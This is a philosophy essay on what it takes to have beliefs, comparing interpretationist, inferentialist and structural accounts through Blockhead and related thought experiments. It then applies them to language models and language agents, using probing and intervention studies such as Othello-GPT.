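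The concept of knowledge shows how the second tier is supposed to work. Anyone who has this concept will infer that Ann doesn't know the time if her belief about it is false. If her belief is true and justified, they will normally infer that she knows the time, but they will withdraw that inference if they learn that she read a stopped clock that happened to be right. No short definition of knowledge has survived counterexamples like this, yet a ranked set of such inferences can sort most cases correctly. On Chalmers's theory, the concept's content is whatever makes these inferences preserve truth across as many possible situations as it can.

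Not every inference should count towards a word's meaning. Someone might infer from "Bob is a bachelor" both that Bob is unmarried and that he is untidy, but only the first inference seems to have anything to do with the meaning of "bachelor". Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, use a similar example to argue that a word's meaning can't be its whole role in inference. Suppose you think that brown cows are dangerous, but that hardly any cows are dangerous and hardly any brown things are. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but the phrase's role for you includes an inference to "dangerous" that doesn't come from the roles of those two words.

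An inferentialist could reply that only inferences guaranteed by meaning count, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal". But as Fodor and Lepore point out, most inferentialists deny that a principled line separates these inferences from the rest. Chalmers accepts the line, and holds that content depends on inferences without being identical to them. But it is hard for him to say which inferences matter without mentioning what they are about. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, they might be the ones someone finds compelling without basing them on anything else, or the ones she would never give up. Chalmers admits that these tests are imperfect, and he regards this difficulty as the most serious objection to his theory.

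Williams makes the same point in his reply. He says an inferentialist needs more than five or six good examples. They need a general rule that pairs every second-tier concept any thinker could have with the inferences that fix its content. Williams has suggestions about logical words and about moral wrongness, which he connects with blame, but he has no idea how to extend them to the concepts of a cat, a game or a carburettor. Octopuses' and aliens' concepts would be harder still. His own theory doesn't need a general rule, because it says a concept means whatever makes the whole thinker most rational. He can give the same explanation as an inferentialist when this depends mainly on a few inferences, and an approximate one when it doesn't.

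Chalmers would answer that we can explain the concept of a cat in terms of which animals someone would count as cats and what she would infer about them. This is plausible but incomplete, because people make countless inferences about cats and he still has to say which ones matter.

Williams admits that the two views could become hard to tell apart. An inferentialist might take all of a thinker's inferences into account, treat almost any change of mind as an inference, and look for the contents that make the whole collection most reasonable. Williams doubts that "inferentialism" would still be a useful name for this view.

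One difference that would remain is whether we want a thinker's inferences to preserve truth or to be reasonable in a wider sense. Chalmers prefers something closer to truth-preservation. He points out that we can easily imagine someone with no morals, and with slightly more effort someone who never learns from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who thinks that if it rains the path will flood, sees that it is raining, and regularly concludes that the path won't flood. He takes this to show that deduction matters much more to content than morality or learning from experience does.

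The brown cow example suggests an advantage of the wider standard. If we had to make your inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" preserve truth, we would have some reason to say that your word "cow" didn't apply to harmless brown cows. The wider standard gives us no such reason, because it requires only that you be reasonable, and someone who has been chased by two brown cows can reasonably have false beliefs about the others. Chalmers agrees that a theory may benefit from considering a thinker's rationality as a whole, since it then doesn't have to select the important inferences.

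His argument still leaves a role for interpretation. He too compares assignments of content and prefers the one on which a body of inferences turns out to be good, although he does this for one concept at a time. But the argument does undermine the idea that structure settles whether Sally has beliefs and then plays no further part. The general pattern, in which perception adds inner sentences and decisions draw on them, makes some of her sentences beliefs, and the details of which sentence leads to which help determine what those sentences mean.

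### Beyond the bubble

Chalmers and Williams also disagree about the "bubble puzzle", the question of why Sally's thoughts about things she can't perceive or act on have their ordinary contents. Chalmers thinks the content of perception should be enough to explain this, without Williams's appeal to substantive rationality.

Suppose Sally's bubble extends for 100 metres, and she can see that two rocks inside it are one metre apart. If she has an inner symbol for that relation, and it means the same wherever it occurs, she can use it to think about things outside the bubble. For example, she can think of a tree at the far end of a row of 200 such distances. For Chalmers, it is enough that Sally can take what she sees at face value and form a belief with the same content, whether or not perception and thought use the same symbols. He thinks interpreters should respect this step even if some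 philosophers deny that rationality requires it, because it preserves truth.

Williams replies that it is hard to give a perceptual symbol such a precise content. His theory assigns a content to a whole perceptual state, based on what the state has the function of responding to, so someone would have to extend it to the state's parts. Perhaps one part has the function of responding when something is one metre from something else. We can define two things as a "schmetre" apart if they are one metre apart and within the region that Sally or her ancestors have ever perceived, or two metres apart and outside it. Everything that ever activated this part of her visual system was both a metre and a schmetre from something else, so the part seems to have the function of responding to schmetres as much as to metres. If so, her thought about the tree may not be about a distance of 200 metres.

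Another of Williams's objections applies even inside the bubble. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee are at a party, and we pair Ann with Cal and Bob with Dee. Two people are "schnext" to each other if their partners are next to each other, so Ann is schnext to Bob when Cal is standing next to Dee. Whenever any two people are next to each other, some two people are schnext to each other, and vice versa. So if a detector's function is to respond whenever anyone is next to anyone, we could equally well say that it detects people who are schnext to each other.

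Chalmers could answer that a detector's function depends on why it was useful. Sally's ancestors benefited from detecting metres because real distances affect how far one has to reach or jump, and schmetres explain nothing. This answer is promising, but it relies on the difference between properties that explain things and bizarre ones that don't. Williams relies on the same difference when he says what it is reasonable for Sally to believe. He describes a strategic choice between a richer theory of perceptual content and a thinner one with more help from rationality. On either strategy, we need something besides the structure of Sally's separate inner symbols to rule out deviant meanings.

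### A different set of candidates for each kind of thinker

Chalmers also noticed a gap in Williams's book. Williams said his theory could apply to creatures without a language of thought, but he defined an interpretation as an assignment of contents to word-like parts. He had also agreed with Pautz that a believer needn't have a separate state for each belief, so he needed a new definition. He wanted it to cover thinkers who use maps, and he didn't want to assume that octopuses, aliens, group agents or future general AI would think in sentences.

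He now pictures a space of possible interpretations for each thinker, each a complete hypothesis about what the thinker believes and wants at every time. Interpretations can differ in how finely they assign contents, and the right level of detail depends on the thinker's inner workings.

| Type of interpretation | What it gives a content to | How it produces a list of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-like | Word-like parts, with rules for combining them | The rules give whole sentences a content, and the sentences that play the belief role give the list |
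| Map-like | Presumably the symbols on a map and their arrangement | Presumably by rules for reading the map |
| State by state | Separate inner states without word-like parts | The states that play the belief role give the list |
| Whole-person | The whole person at a time | Directly |

Williams calls the most finely detailed space that is relevant to creatures of a thinker's kind the space "tailored" for that thinker. He then states his theory in two biconditionals, or "if and only if" claims, which he thinks hold for every possible thinker:

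1. A thinker believes that p if and only if the correct interpretation in its tailored space credits it with the belief that p.
2. An interpretation in a given space is correct if and only if, of all those in the space, it makes the thinker most rational, given its evidence and its dispositions to act.

Suppose Sally has an inner sentence with two parts, one standing for tomatoes and the other for the place where she is. The correct sentence-like interpretation gives each part its content and includes a rule for combining them, which implies that the sentence means there is a tomato here. If the sentence plays the belief role, we can move to a state-by-state interpretation, on which this state is the belief that there is a tomato here. We can then add Sally's implicit beliefs, such as the belief that there is something to eat here, to get a list of everything she believes at the time. Williams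 suggests that these implicit beliefs might be dispositions to form the corresponding inner sentences.

A whole-person interpretation gives us the same kind of list without the earlier steps, so we can compare thinkers who work in different ways. The network twin has no inner sentence about the tomato, but "there is a tomato here" can appear on both her list and Sally's.

Chalmers asked how a theory that didn't presuppose inner sentences could lead to the right account of creatures that have them. The new definition answers this by having an interpreter start with the most detailed space that suits the thinker, so she never has to recover the meanings of inner words from a coarser description. But the theory still needs an independent account of the belief role, because without one the interpreter couldn't tell which of Sally's sentences belong on the list.

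It also needs an account of kinds. If the network twin belonged to the same kind as Sally because both were human, the twin's tailored space would contain only interpretations of inner sentences that the twin doesn't have. So a kind has to be a type of inner organisation, not a species. The account would then have to specify how similar two brains must be to share a space, and how to treat a thinker who uses sentences for some purposes and maps for others.

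### Does Blockhead have an interpretation of its own?

Williams claims his new theory still excludes Blockhead. He grants that a Blockhead version of Sally would respond to evidence exactly as she does. But it doesn't have inner states that correspond to hers, so its tailored space doesn't overlap with hers. The detailed interpretation that is correct for Sally therefore can't be correct for Blockhead.

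This is true, but the same goes for the network twin. She has no inner sentences either, so Sally's detailed interpretation can't be correct for her, and Williams thinks that she might share Sally's beliefs all the same. What matters is whether Blockhead has a correct interpretation of its own. Williams doesn't address this question. The following argument is an inference from his two biconditionals, not something he says:

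1. Blockhead has no inner sentences, maps or separate belief states, so whole-person interpretations are the most detailed ones that suit it.
2. The correct interpretation of Blockhead is therefore the whole-person interpretation that makes it most rational, given its evidence and its dispositions to act.
3. If Blockhead has the same evidence and dispositions as Sally, a list of beliefs and desires that makes good sense of what Sally does will make equally good sense of what Blockhead does.
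4. So Blockhead has beliefs, and probably much the same ones as Sally.

If this argument works, the robot that cancelled Mabel's newspaper believed that Mabel was dead. It doesn't matter that each of its actions had a separate entry in the table, because a whole-person interpretation doesn't have to identify any inner state as the belief.

Williams could object to the third step by arguing that Blockhead has no evidence. He thinks a perception gives someone a reason to believe something only if it is part of a cognitive system that works properly and has the purpose of producing true beliefs. A lookup table that came together by accident has no purposes, so it would have no evidence. But a designed Blockhead might have purposes, since its designers could have installed its cameras to detect tomatoes. And if creatures run by lookup tables had evolved, their states would have biological functions,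 as Sally's do.

He might add that no lookup table contains a system for forming beliefs, only one for producing suitable movements. That may be right, but it is a condition on how a thinker works inside, and the tailored spaces don't supply it. He would also have to state the condition without excluding the network twin.

A more direct reply is to deny the first step and say that no interpretation suits Blockhead. Only creatures that met some further condition would then have whole-person interpretations. Pautz mentions two ways Williams might exclude Blockhead without requiring a separate state for each belief. One is to add a "causality condition", which Pautz finds in the work of David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. The other is to give consciousness a larger role. But Williams also wants to deny that pseudo-Blockhead, which is conscious, has Sally's beliefs, so an appeal to consciousness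 alone won't be enough.

A suitable causal condition could require that, when an interpretation explains several of a creature's actions by the same belief, those actions depend on a common process inside the creature rather than on separately stored responses. Suppose the network twin learns that the fruit on a certain vine is rotten. If a single adjustment to her network makes her stop eating the fruit, stop offering it to her brother and start throwing it at her enemies, she meets the condition. Blockhead fails the condition because each of its actions comes from a separate entry.

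A defender of Blockhead could point out that its actions have a common cause, which is its current place in the table. If we moved it to a place it would have reached by hearing that Mabel was well, we would change everything it was going to do about Mabel at once. The rest of its behaviour might stay the same, but only because the programmers had written matching entries in both parts of the table. If they had made a mistake in one entry, the others wouldn't have changed. The network twin's actions fit together because the same connections help to produce them. The condition therefore has to concern how the actions are produced, not just whether one change would affect them all.

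This condition makes structure and interpretation harder to separate than they first seemed. To apply it, we have to know which actions should share an underlying process. Cancelling a newspaper and correcting a nephew have little in common as movements, but they belong together because both make sense for someone who believes that Mabel is dead. So we have to propose an interpretation of Blockhead before we can check whether its inner processes are organised in the way that interpretation requires.

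This isn't viciously circular. Detectives often guess who committed a series of burglaries and then look for evidence that the same person was at each scene. But an engineer couldn't use this method to certify a machine as a possible believer from its wiring diagram, without knowing what it thinks about. The engineer would need a more general condition, such as that most of a creature's responses come from shared processes, whatever those responses are about. Blockhead would fail this condition too, but a creature with shared processes for digestion and balance and a lookup table for everything else might pass.

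### Two jobs for structure

An entry requirement determines whether a system has any beliefs, but in Williams's new theory, structure mainly determines the candidates from which an interpretation is chosen. A two-factor theorist who wants to deny that Blockhead has beliefs needs an entry requirement, because narrowing the candidates rules out belief only if none remain.

Selecting the candidate interpretations can still affect what a thinker believes. Suppose your inner words for red and green swap places for ten seconds. If every candidate must give each inner word one meaning throughout your life, you may believe during those seconds that grass looks red. A network twin with the same experiences and dispositions has no inner words to swap, so the best interpretation of her as a whole person will imply that she believes grass looks green. You and she would have different beliefs, although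 neither of you could have noticed any difference.

Williams could avoid this by including candidate interpretations on which a word changes its meaning for ten seconds. But one reason to interpret inner words is that a word's use in one thought limits what it can mean in others. If meanings could change whenever it was convenient, interpreters would have fewer ways to rule out deviant contents.

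A theorist could use structure for both jobs, with a weak entry requirement that excludes lookup tables and a more detailed description of each thinker's inner states to select the candidates. An interpretationist who accepts that Blockhead has beliefs could adopt Williams's two biconditionals without any entry requirement. The choice affects what follows if neuroscientists find that human brains contain no inner sentences. If inner sentences were an entry requirement, that discovery would threaten the claim that anyone has beliefs. If they only selected the candidates, we would still have beliefs, but we would have been considering the wrong kind of interpretation.

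## Language models as a test of the accounts

Language models answer questions and explain their answers much as people with beliefs do, but their inner workings are very different from those of a human brain. Researchers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people credit the models with human-like capacities and others see only shallow pattern matching, partly because they disagree about what language and cognition are.

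A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of layers. At each layer, a token's list can take in information from the lists for earlier tokens. The final list for the last token determines the probabilities. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

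The permanent numbers that control these calculations are the model's weights. Engineers train a model by showing it the beginnings of real passages and adjusting the weights to make the actual next token more probable. They usually then adjust the weights further so that the model gives answers that people rate highly. The numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text are its activations. The small networks that Ramsey and colleagues built likewise had long-lasting connections and short-lived patterns of activity.

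### What behaviour alone supports

Interpretationists can argue fairly directly that language models have beliefs, because they need only show that crediting the models with beliefs explains the models' behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by whether they predict accurately, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts very little, as does the explanation that Dennett's lectern stays still because it wants to.

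Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like. It might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation of this answer from the model's weights and training text would be far too complicated to use. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and that it has some general beliefs about such people. Attributing beliefs helps even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

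The argument assumes both that interpretationism is true and that explanations of this kind work well for enough of what models do. Lederman and Mahowald defend the second premise and mostly leave the first to others. They accept that if a model contradicted itself wildly on every subject, interpretationists would have to say that it had no beliefs. They don't expect discoveries about a model's internal workings to show that it has no beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people have none. Someone who requires a particular inner structure could agree with all their predictions about Lu and still deny that the model believes anything.

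They do offer some evidence for the conclusion that doesn't assume interpretationism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and state true facts using the name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If the model has intentions, this theory explains how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

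Perhaps the user's intentions explain why the name refers to Robespierre instead. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still refer to him if a random process had generated the same request. That judgement isn't very secure, and one could deny that the name refers to anything. They have some sympathy with that response, so the example gives only modest support to the claim that models have beliefs.

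Even if we grant both premises, it isn't obvious which beliefs to attribute to the model. It might believe that Lu holds office hours and want to tell us the truth. Or it might believe that people who describe professors usually mention office hours, and want to write what such people would write. Both interpretations predict the same list, and the second also seems reasonable, since the model's evidence is mostly text. Sally's choice of a tomato raised a similar difficulty, because she might have believed only that something red and round was there.

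Just as it helped to look at more of Sally's life, it would help to look at how a model handles tasks where success depends on the facts and not on what people usually write. Suppose a model that controls a delivery robot learns of an unusual change to Lu's office hours and sends the robot at the new time. A belief about Lu explains this better than a belief about descriptions of professors. A chatbot that only answers questions gives us much less evidence for deciding between the two.

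Lederman and Mahowald deny beliefs to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does. An interpretationist can therefore care about how a program works when that affects what it will do. This reason lets Lederman and Mahowald exclude the clumsy imitators that people have built, but not Blockhead, the perfect imitator that Block imagined, because Blockhead makes no mistakes that would reveal how it works.

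Schwitzgebel thinks that if behaviour is what matters, as superficialists hold, robots and language models may soon have beliefs, and perhaps already do. He thinks the question is harder if belief also requires conscious experience.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief" so that we can discuss what a model takes to be true without first settling what belief is. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desire in the same way.

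Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" something if it behaves in a way that can be interpreted as believing it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Suppose someone tells a model that a museum closes on Mondays and asks it to plan a week in the city, and it schedules the museum for Tuesday. We can say that the model quasi-believes that the museum closes on Mondays and quasi-desires to produce a useful plan. An interpretationist will say these are a real belief and a real desire. A two-factor theorist will want to know more about how the model works before agreeing.

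People and Blockhead also have quasi-beliefs, since we can interpret their behaviour in the same way. The prefix "quasi-" doesn't mean that the belief is fake, and the claim that language models have only quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument.

A model might still have no quasi-beliefs if it behaved too erratically for us to interpret. Chalmers replies that if a model is consistent about enough things, we can attribute many quasi-beliefs to it and hold back on subjects where it keeps contradicting itself. This seems right, and it is how we treat people, who can have confused views about tax and definite ones about where they live.

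In the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and he thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has quasi-beliefs or actual beliefs.

Chalmers could reply that an appropriate scheme of interpretation must meet standards like Lederman and Mahowald's. ELIZA asks about a user's father because the user typed the word "father", and it would do the same if the user had typed it by accident. Crediting it with curiosity gives us worse predictions. So the definition needn't treat ELIZA and a language model alike, but much depends on what counts as "appropriate".

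Whether we must decide if a model really believes anything depends on what we want to know. Someone who wants a good plan for her week needs to know only what the model quasi-believes about the museum. The philosophical question remains. DeVita's draft *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. If he is right, some systems have quasi-beliefs but no beliefs, and the separate term lets us describe those systems without contradicting him.

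Another question is what has the quasi-beliefs. Suppose two people use the same model in separate conversations, and one tells it that the museum closes on Mondays while the other says Tuesdays. One set of weights would then produce conflicting quasi-beliefs. Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

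If so, a two-factor theorist has to be careful about where she looks for the right inner structure. The weights are the same in both conversations, so they can't by themselves determine what each quasi-agent takes to be true about the museum. The model's activations differ, but the program can discard them and compute them again from the text. The most durable difference may be in the stored text. Some philosophers have defended something close to the view that part of a transcript can be a belief, though it sounds odd.

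### Agents with written memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program added the agent's observations to a file in English, then used the language model to pick out the important ones and write a plan for each day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do.

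Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider theories of belief in order of how much inner structure they require. They begin with interpretationism and with theories such as Stalnaker's, on which belief and desire consist in dispositions to act. Neither kind requires any particular inner structure. The agent acts in ways that would tend to bring about a successful party if the sentences in its memory were true, so they conclude that it has beliefs and desires on any plausible theory of these kinds.

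They then consider Schwitzgebel's theory, which counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief. On this theory, an agent with no experiences is at most a borderline case of a believer. They think most philosophers don't tie belief to consciousness so closely.

Finally, they argue that the agent meets Fodor's conditions. The sentences in its memory have meanings, they affect what it does, and common-sense generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. They conclude that the agent has a language of thought, and that "their language of thought is English!" They admit an important exception, which is that the agents may not qualify if a belief must work the way psychologists find that beliefs work in people. The agents are built very differently from us.

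The case shows that a system can have a separate, lasting vehicle for each of many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that a network's brief patterns of activity could be long-standing beliefs, but a sentence in the agent's file lasts until someone deletes it. An experimenter could remove the sentence about the party and leave the others alone. Unlike Stich's imaginary television screen, which a surgeon could remove without changing anything, the file affects the agent's plans.

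Whether the agent thinks in English is less clear. The file only stores sentences, and a language model does the reasoning. Fodor's view requires thinking itself to be a process that works on the parts of inner sentences, and we can't tell from the file whether the model works this way. Someone with a very bad memory might keep a diary in English of everything she learned, but reason about it by picturing maps instead of using English sentences.

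The agent's desires raise another difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the agent believes that p if its memory contains a sentence with that content, and desires that p if its memory contains a sentence of the form "You desire that p". But the content of "You desire that there be a party" is that the agent desires a party, so their rules count this one sentence as both the agent's belief that it desires a party and its desire for one.

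People can believe that they want something and be wrong. A man might sincerely think he wants to be a doctor and never do anything about it. If one sentence is both the belief and the desire, it is hard to see how the agent could make this mistake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the sentence is a desire only because the program puts it into the planning process in a special way. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the sentence is a desire because of how the program and the model use it, not because of its wording.

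### Decoding and use

To find out how a language model uses information, researchers often start with a probe, a separate and usually much simpler program that is trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers might give the model many sentences that they already know to be true or false and record its activations for each one. They train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest, without ever giving it the sentences themselves.

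Suppose the activations for each sentence were just two numbers, x and y. "Paris is in France" might produce x = 3 and y = 1, and "Paris is in Spain" might produce x = 1 and y = 2. A probe could calculate 2x − y − 2 and classify a sentence as true if the result was above zero. The result would be 3 for the first sentence and −2 for the second, so the probe would classify both correctly. A real probe works with thousands of numbers, but it can use the same kind of formula.

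If the probe also got new sentences right, we would know that the activations carried information that correlated with truth, but not that the model used it. A detective may be able to tell from the mud on a walker's boots which field she crossed, but the walker doesn't use the mud to find her way home. The probe might also have picked up something other than truth, such as whether people often write sentences of that kind.

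In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a model called Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability, even though Othello has far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them all. The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

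One could explain that success without supposing that the model kept track of the board. Its activations might record only the list of moves, and a powerful probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the position from them. The probe would then be like an accountant who works out a firm's profits from a box of receipts, even though nobody at the firm may have known them.

So the researchers changed the activations. If the part that the probe reads as "this square is black" is the model's own record of the square, changing it to read "white" should change which moves the model treats as legal, and it did. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because a model that didn't use a record of the board wouldn't adjust its moves to fit a position that nobody had played.

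The experiment also gives us a reason to interpret the activations as being about the board. If they only summarised the list of moves, it would be surprising that a change to one square had exactly the effects that a different board would have. In Williams's terms, inner structure helps to select the right interpretation here.

But the experiment doesn't justify saying that Othello-GPT believes a square is black. As far as this experiment shows, the state only helps predict legal moves. The model doesn't play to win, warn anyone about a trap or choose between a safe move and a risky one. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so representing the board may not show that a system can represent how physical things affect each other. Other researchers have found that Othello-GPT seems to predict moves from positions using thousands of narrow rules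 rather than a few general ones.

### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have robust inner representations and, separately, whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think almost every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two. For representation, they collect five conditions from different theories and argue that models meet all of them:

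- **Information:** the activations must carry information about the world, as probes suggest they do.
- **Causal power:** they must affect what the model writes. If researchers give a model "I ate these" and change its representation of "these" from plural to singular, they can test whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples".
- **Familiar patterns of reasoning:** the model must use its representations roughly as common sense would lead us to expect, for instance by applying what it has learned to new cases.
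- **Matching structure:** relations among the representations must mirror relations among the things they represent. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of only some compass directions in a grid, and it could then describe the others.
- **Selection:** a process like evolution must have shaped the representations. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough, although engineers adjust a model's weights in a definite direction and mutations are random.

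They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. Their argument depends on taking the conditions for representation from theories that explain it in physical terms. They set aside theories on which representation depends on basic facts about conscious experience, so a philosopher who holds such a theory, such as Pautz, could accept all of the experimental results and still reject the conclusion.

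Some of the evidence is also unfavourable. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when asked about "B is A", and models that do well on ordinary tests can have incoherent maps of a city. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the representations may be present but very complicated and sensitive to context. That could be true, but this kind of explanation fits almost any failure, so it needs independent support.

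Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about action. They think the answer depends mainly on whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. The behaviour of models in games suggests that some of them make rich plans, but they don't regard this as decisive, so they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

This is a more demanding test than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply to their agents, whose goals are written into their memories from the start. Both papers can be right, because a model and an agent built around it are different systems. An agent with a file of aims may pursue the same ones for weeks, even if the model inside it adopts whatever aims its instructions suggest and so may have no stable goals. So a two-factor theorist who finds the right states inside a model should still ask which larger system those states belong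 to.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out the conditions a state inside a language model would have to meet to count as a belief. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and to use that tag when generating text.

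They look inside the model mostly for methodological reasons. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a representation in general, but some of the usual ways to find out what people believe don't work on language models. Suppose we promise to pay someone 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't, where x is the probability of rain she announces. If she thinks the probability is 70%, she expects 79 cents by announcing 70% and only 70 cents by announcing 100%. So if she wants as much money as possible, she will say what she thinks. A model can't receive the money, and we don't know that it would want it.

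They also thought that the models' behaviour was too limited to tell us much, since models didn't plan far ahead or act robustly on the world. This argument is less convincing for language agents, which do both to some extent. But researchers still have unusually good access to a model's internals, which is a reason to study them even when there is plenty of behaviour to study.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The table lists a rough version of each and whether it mainly concerns structure or fit.

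| Criterion | Rough requirement | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What we decode from the state is usually true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer | Fit with the world |
| Coherence | The decoded contents are consistent, so the model doesn't tag both a sentence and its negation as true | Fit among contents |
| Uniformity | The model represents truth in the same way on different subjects | Structure |
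| Use | The model relies on the representation when it works out what to write | Structure |

Accuracy and coherence resemble the principles that Davidson and Williams use to choose between interpretations, but Herrmann and Levinstein apply these standards to what a decoder reads from a particular inner state, and not only to the whole system. A chatbot could give consistently accurate answers even though the state a probe had picked out was neither accurate nor coherent. That would be a reason to think the probe had found the wrong state.

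Uniformity requires something like the shared processes Davies had in mind. If a model tagged truths about cities in one way and truths about animals in another, a probe trained on cities would fail on animals. But success on both subjects wouldn't prove that the model used a common process, since a probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. To test for one, we would need to change the pattern and see whether the model's answers on both subjects changed.

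The use criterion makes it hard to separate structure from fit completely. Suppose researchers reverse the tag on "the museum closes on Mondays" and the model produces nonsense. The state affects what the model writes, but we have no reason to call it a belief about the museum. If the model instead recommends a Monday visit and stops warning people that the museum is closed, we have a much better reason. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what it would make sense to do if the museum were open on Mondays.

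Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to researchers. They say a state could play a belief-like role inside a model and still fail their standard because we couldn't easily interpret or measure it. This is sensible advice about what to look for, but whether a creature believes something shouldn't depend on how good our instruments are. The criteria are better treated as standards for measuring beliefs than as an account of what belief is.

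They add that if models turn out to have no such representations, describing them as having beliefs probably won't be very useful. For Lederman and Mahowald, the description is useful if it predicts what models do. So if we could reliably predict a model's remarks about Lu but none of its inner states met the four criteria, the two pairs of researchers would disagree about whether it was useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

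### Starting from behaviour

Some philosophers think that researchers should not begin by looking inside a model. Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, criticise what they call the "Common-Sense Methodology". A researcher who follows it finds a candidate state and compares it with three conditions, one each for belief, desire and intention. If the state meets exactly one, she concludes that it is that kind of attitude.

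Friedman and Duede argue that "ecological worries" undermine this method in standard cases. Psychologists usually call a finding ecologically valid if it holds in ordinary life as well as in the laboratory. One could raise a similar worry about probes. Suppose researchers find a state that separates true from false sentences in a list of simple statements about cities. Few users send a model such a list. The state might do nothing, or something quite different, when the model writes a letter.

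Their alternative, which they call "anti-reductionist", is a behavioural analysis that starts with what a system does and considers the setting in which it operates. Starting with behaviour has an advantage, because we can't tell whether a state functions as a belief until we know what the system is doing. When a model writes "the museum is open", it might be advising a tourist, writing dialogue for a character who is lying, or completing a list of common mistakes. A state that tagged the sentence as false should have different effects in each case.

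The objection is strongest against inferring a belief from a probe alone. It is weaker against experiments that change a state and observe what the model does, since those already depend on behaviour. But these experiments can mislead if they cover only one task. Researchers can answer the objection by changing the same state while the model gives advice, writes fiction and makes plans, and checking whether the effects make sense in each case.

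This argument also doesn't show that hidden structure is irrelevant to belief. A two-factor theorist can agree that behaviour is a guide to which inner states to look for, just as a patient's symptoms help a doctor decide which organ to examine. She would disagree only with the claim that, once the behavioural analysis is complete, nothing inside the system could change the conclusion.

### What results would meet each condition?

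The structural conditions on belief came in different strengths, and each requires a different experiment.

| Condition | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared processes | One change inside the model alters many related answers in the expected way | Each change alters only one answer |
| Shared states that serve many aims | The effect of the change also depends sensibly on what the model is trying to do | The state affects quiz answers but not plans or advice |
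| A separate state for each belief | Researchers can reverse one belief and its obvious consequences without disturbing others | Every way of reversing it disturbs unrelated beliefs too |
| Recurring word-like parts | Researchers can move a part from one thought to another with predictable results | Thoughts about the same thing have no reusable part in common |

We have good evidence that at least some networks use shared processes. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned to add as people do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It first memorised examples, but later switched to a general method that treats the numbers as points on a circle. This is like replacing Rosa's hundred separate dispositions with Tom's twenty and a rule. But a pocket calculator also has a general method, so the result doesn't bring the network much closer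 to belief.

To test whether a model has states that serve many aims, researchers would need to follow one piece of information through very different tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that partly does this. Researchers traced the steps from particular inputs to outputs and found that the same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that the model could combine separately stored facts to answer a question. So it seems to reuse at least some of its information. But these tasks all have the same aim, which is to answer a question. A better test would be to change the model's stored fact about the museum and see whether this altered both what it told a friendly tourist and what it told a rival guide it had been told to mislead.

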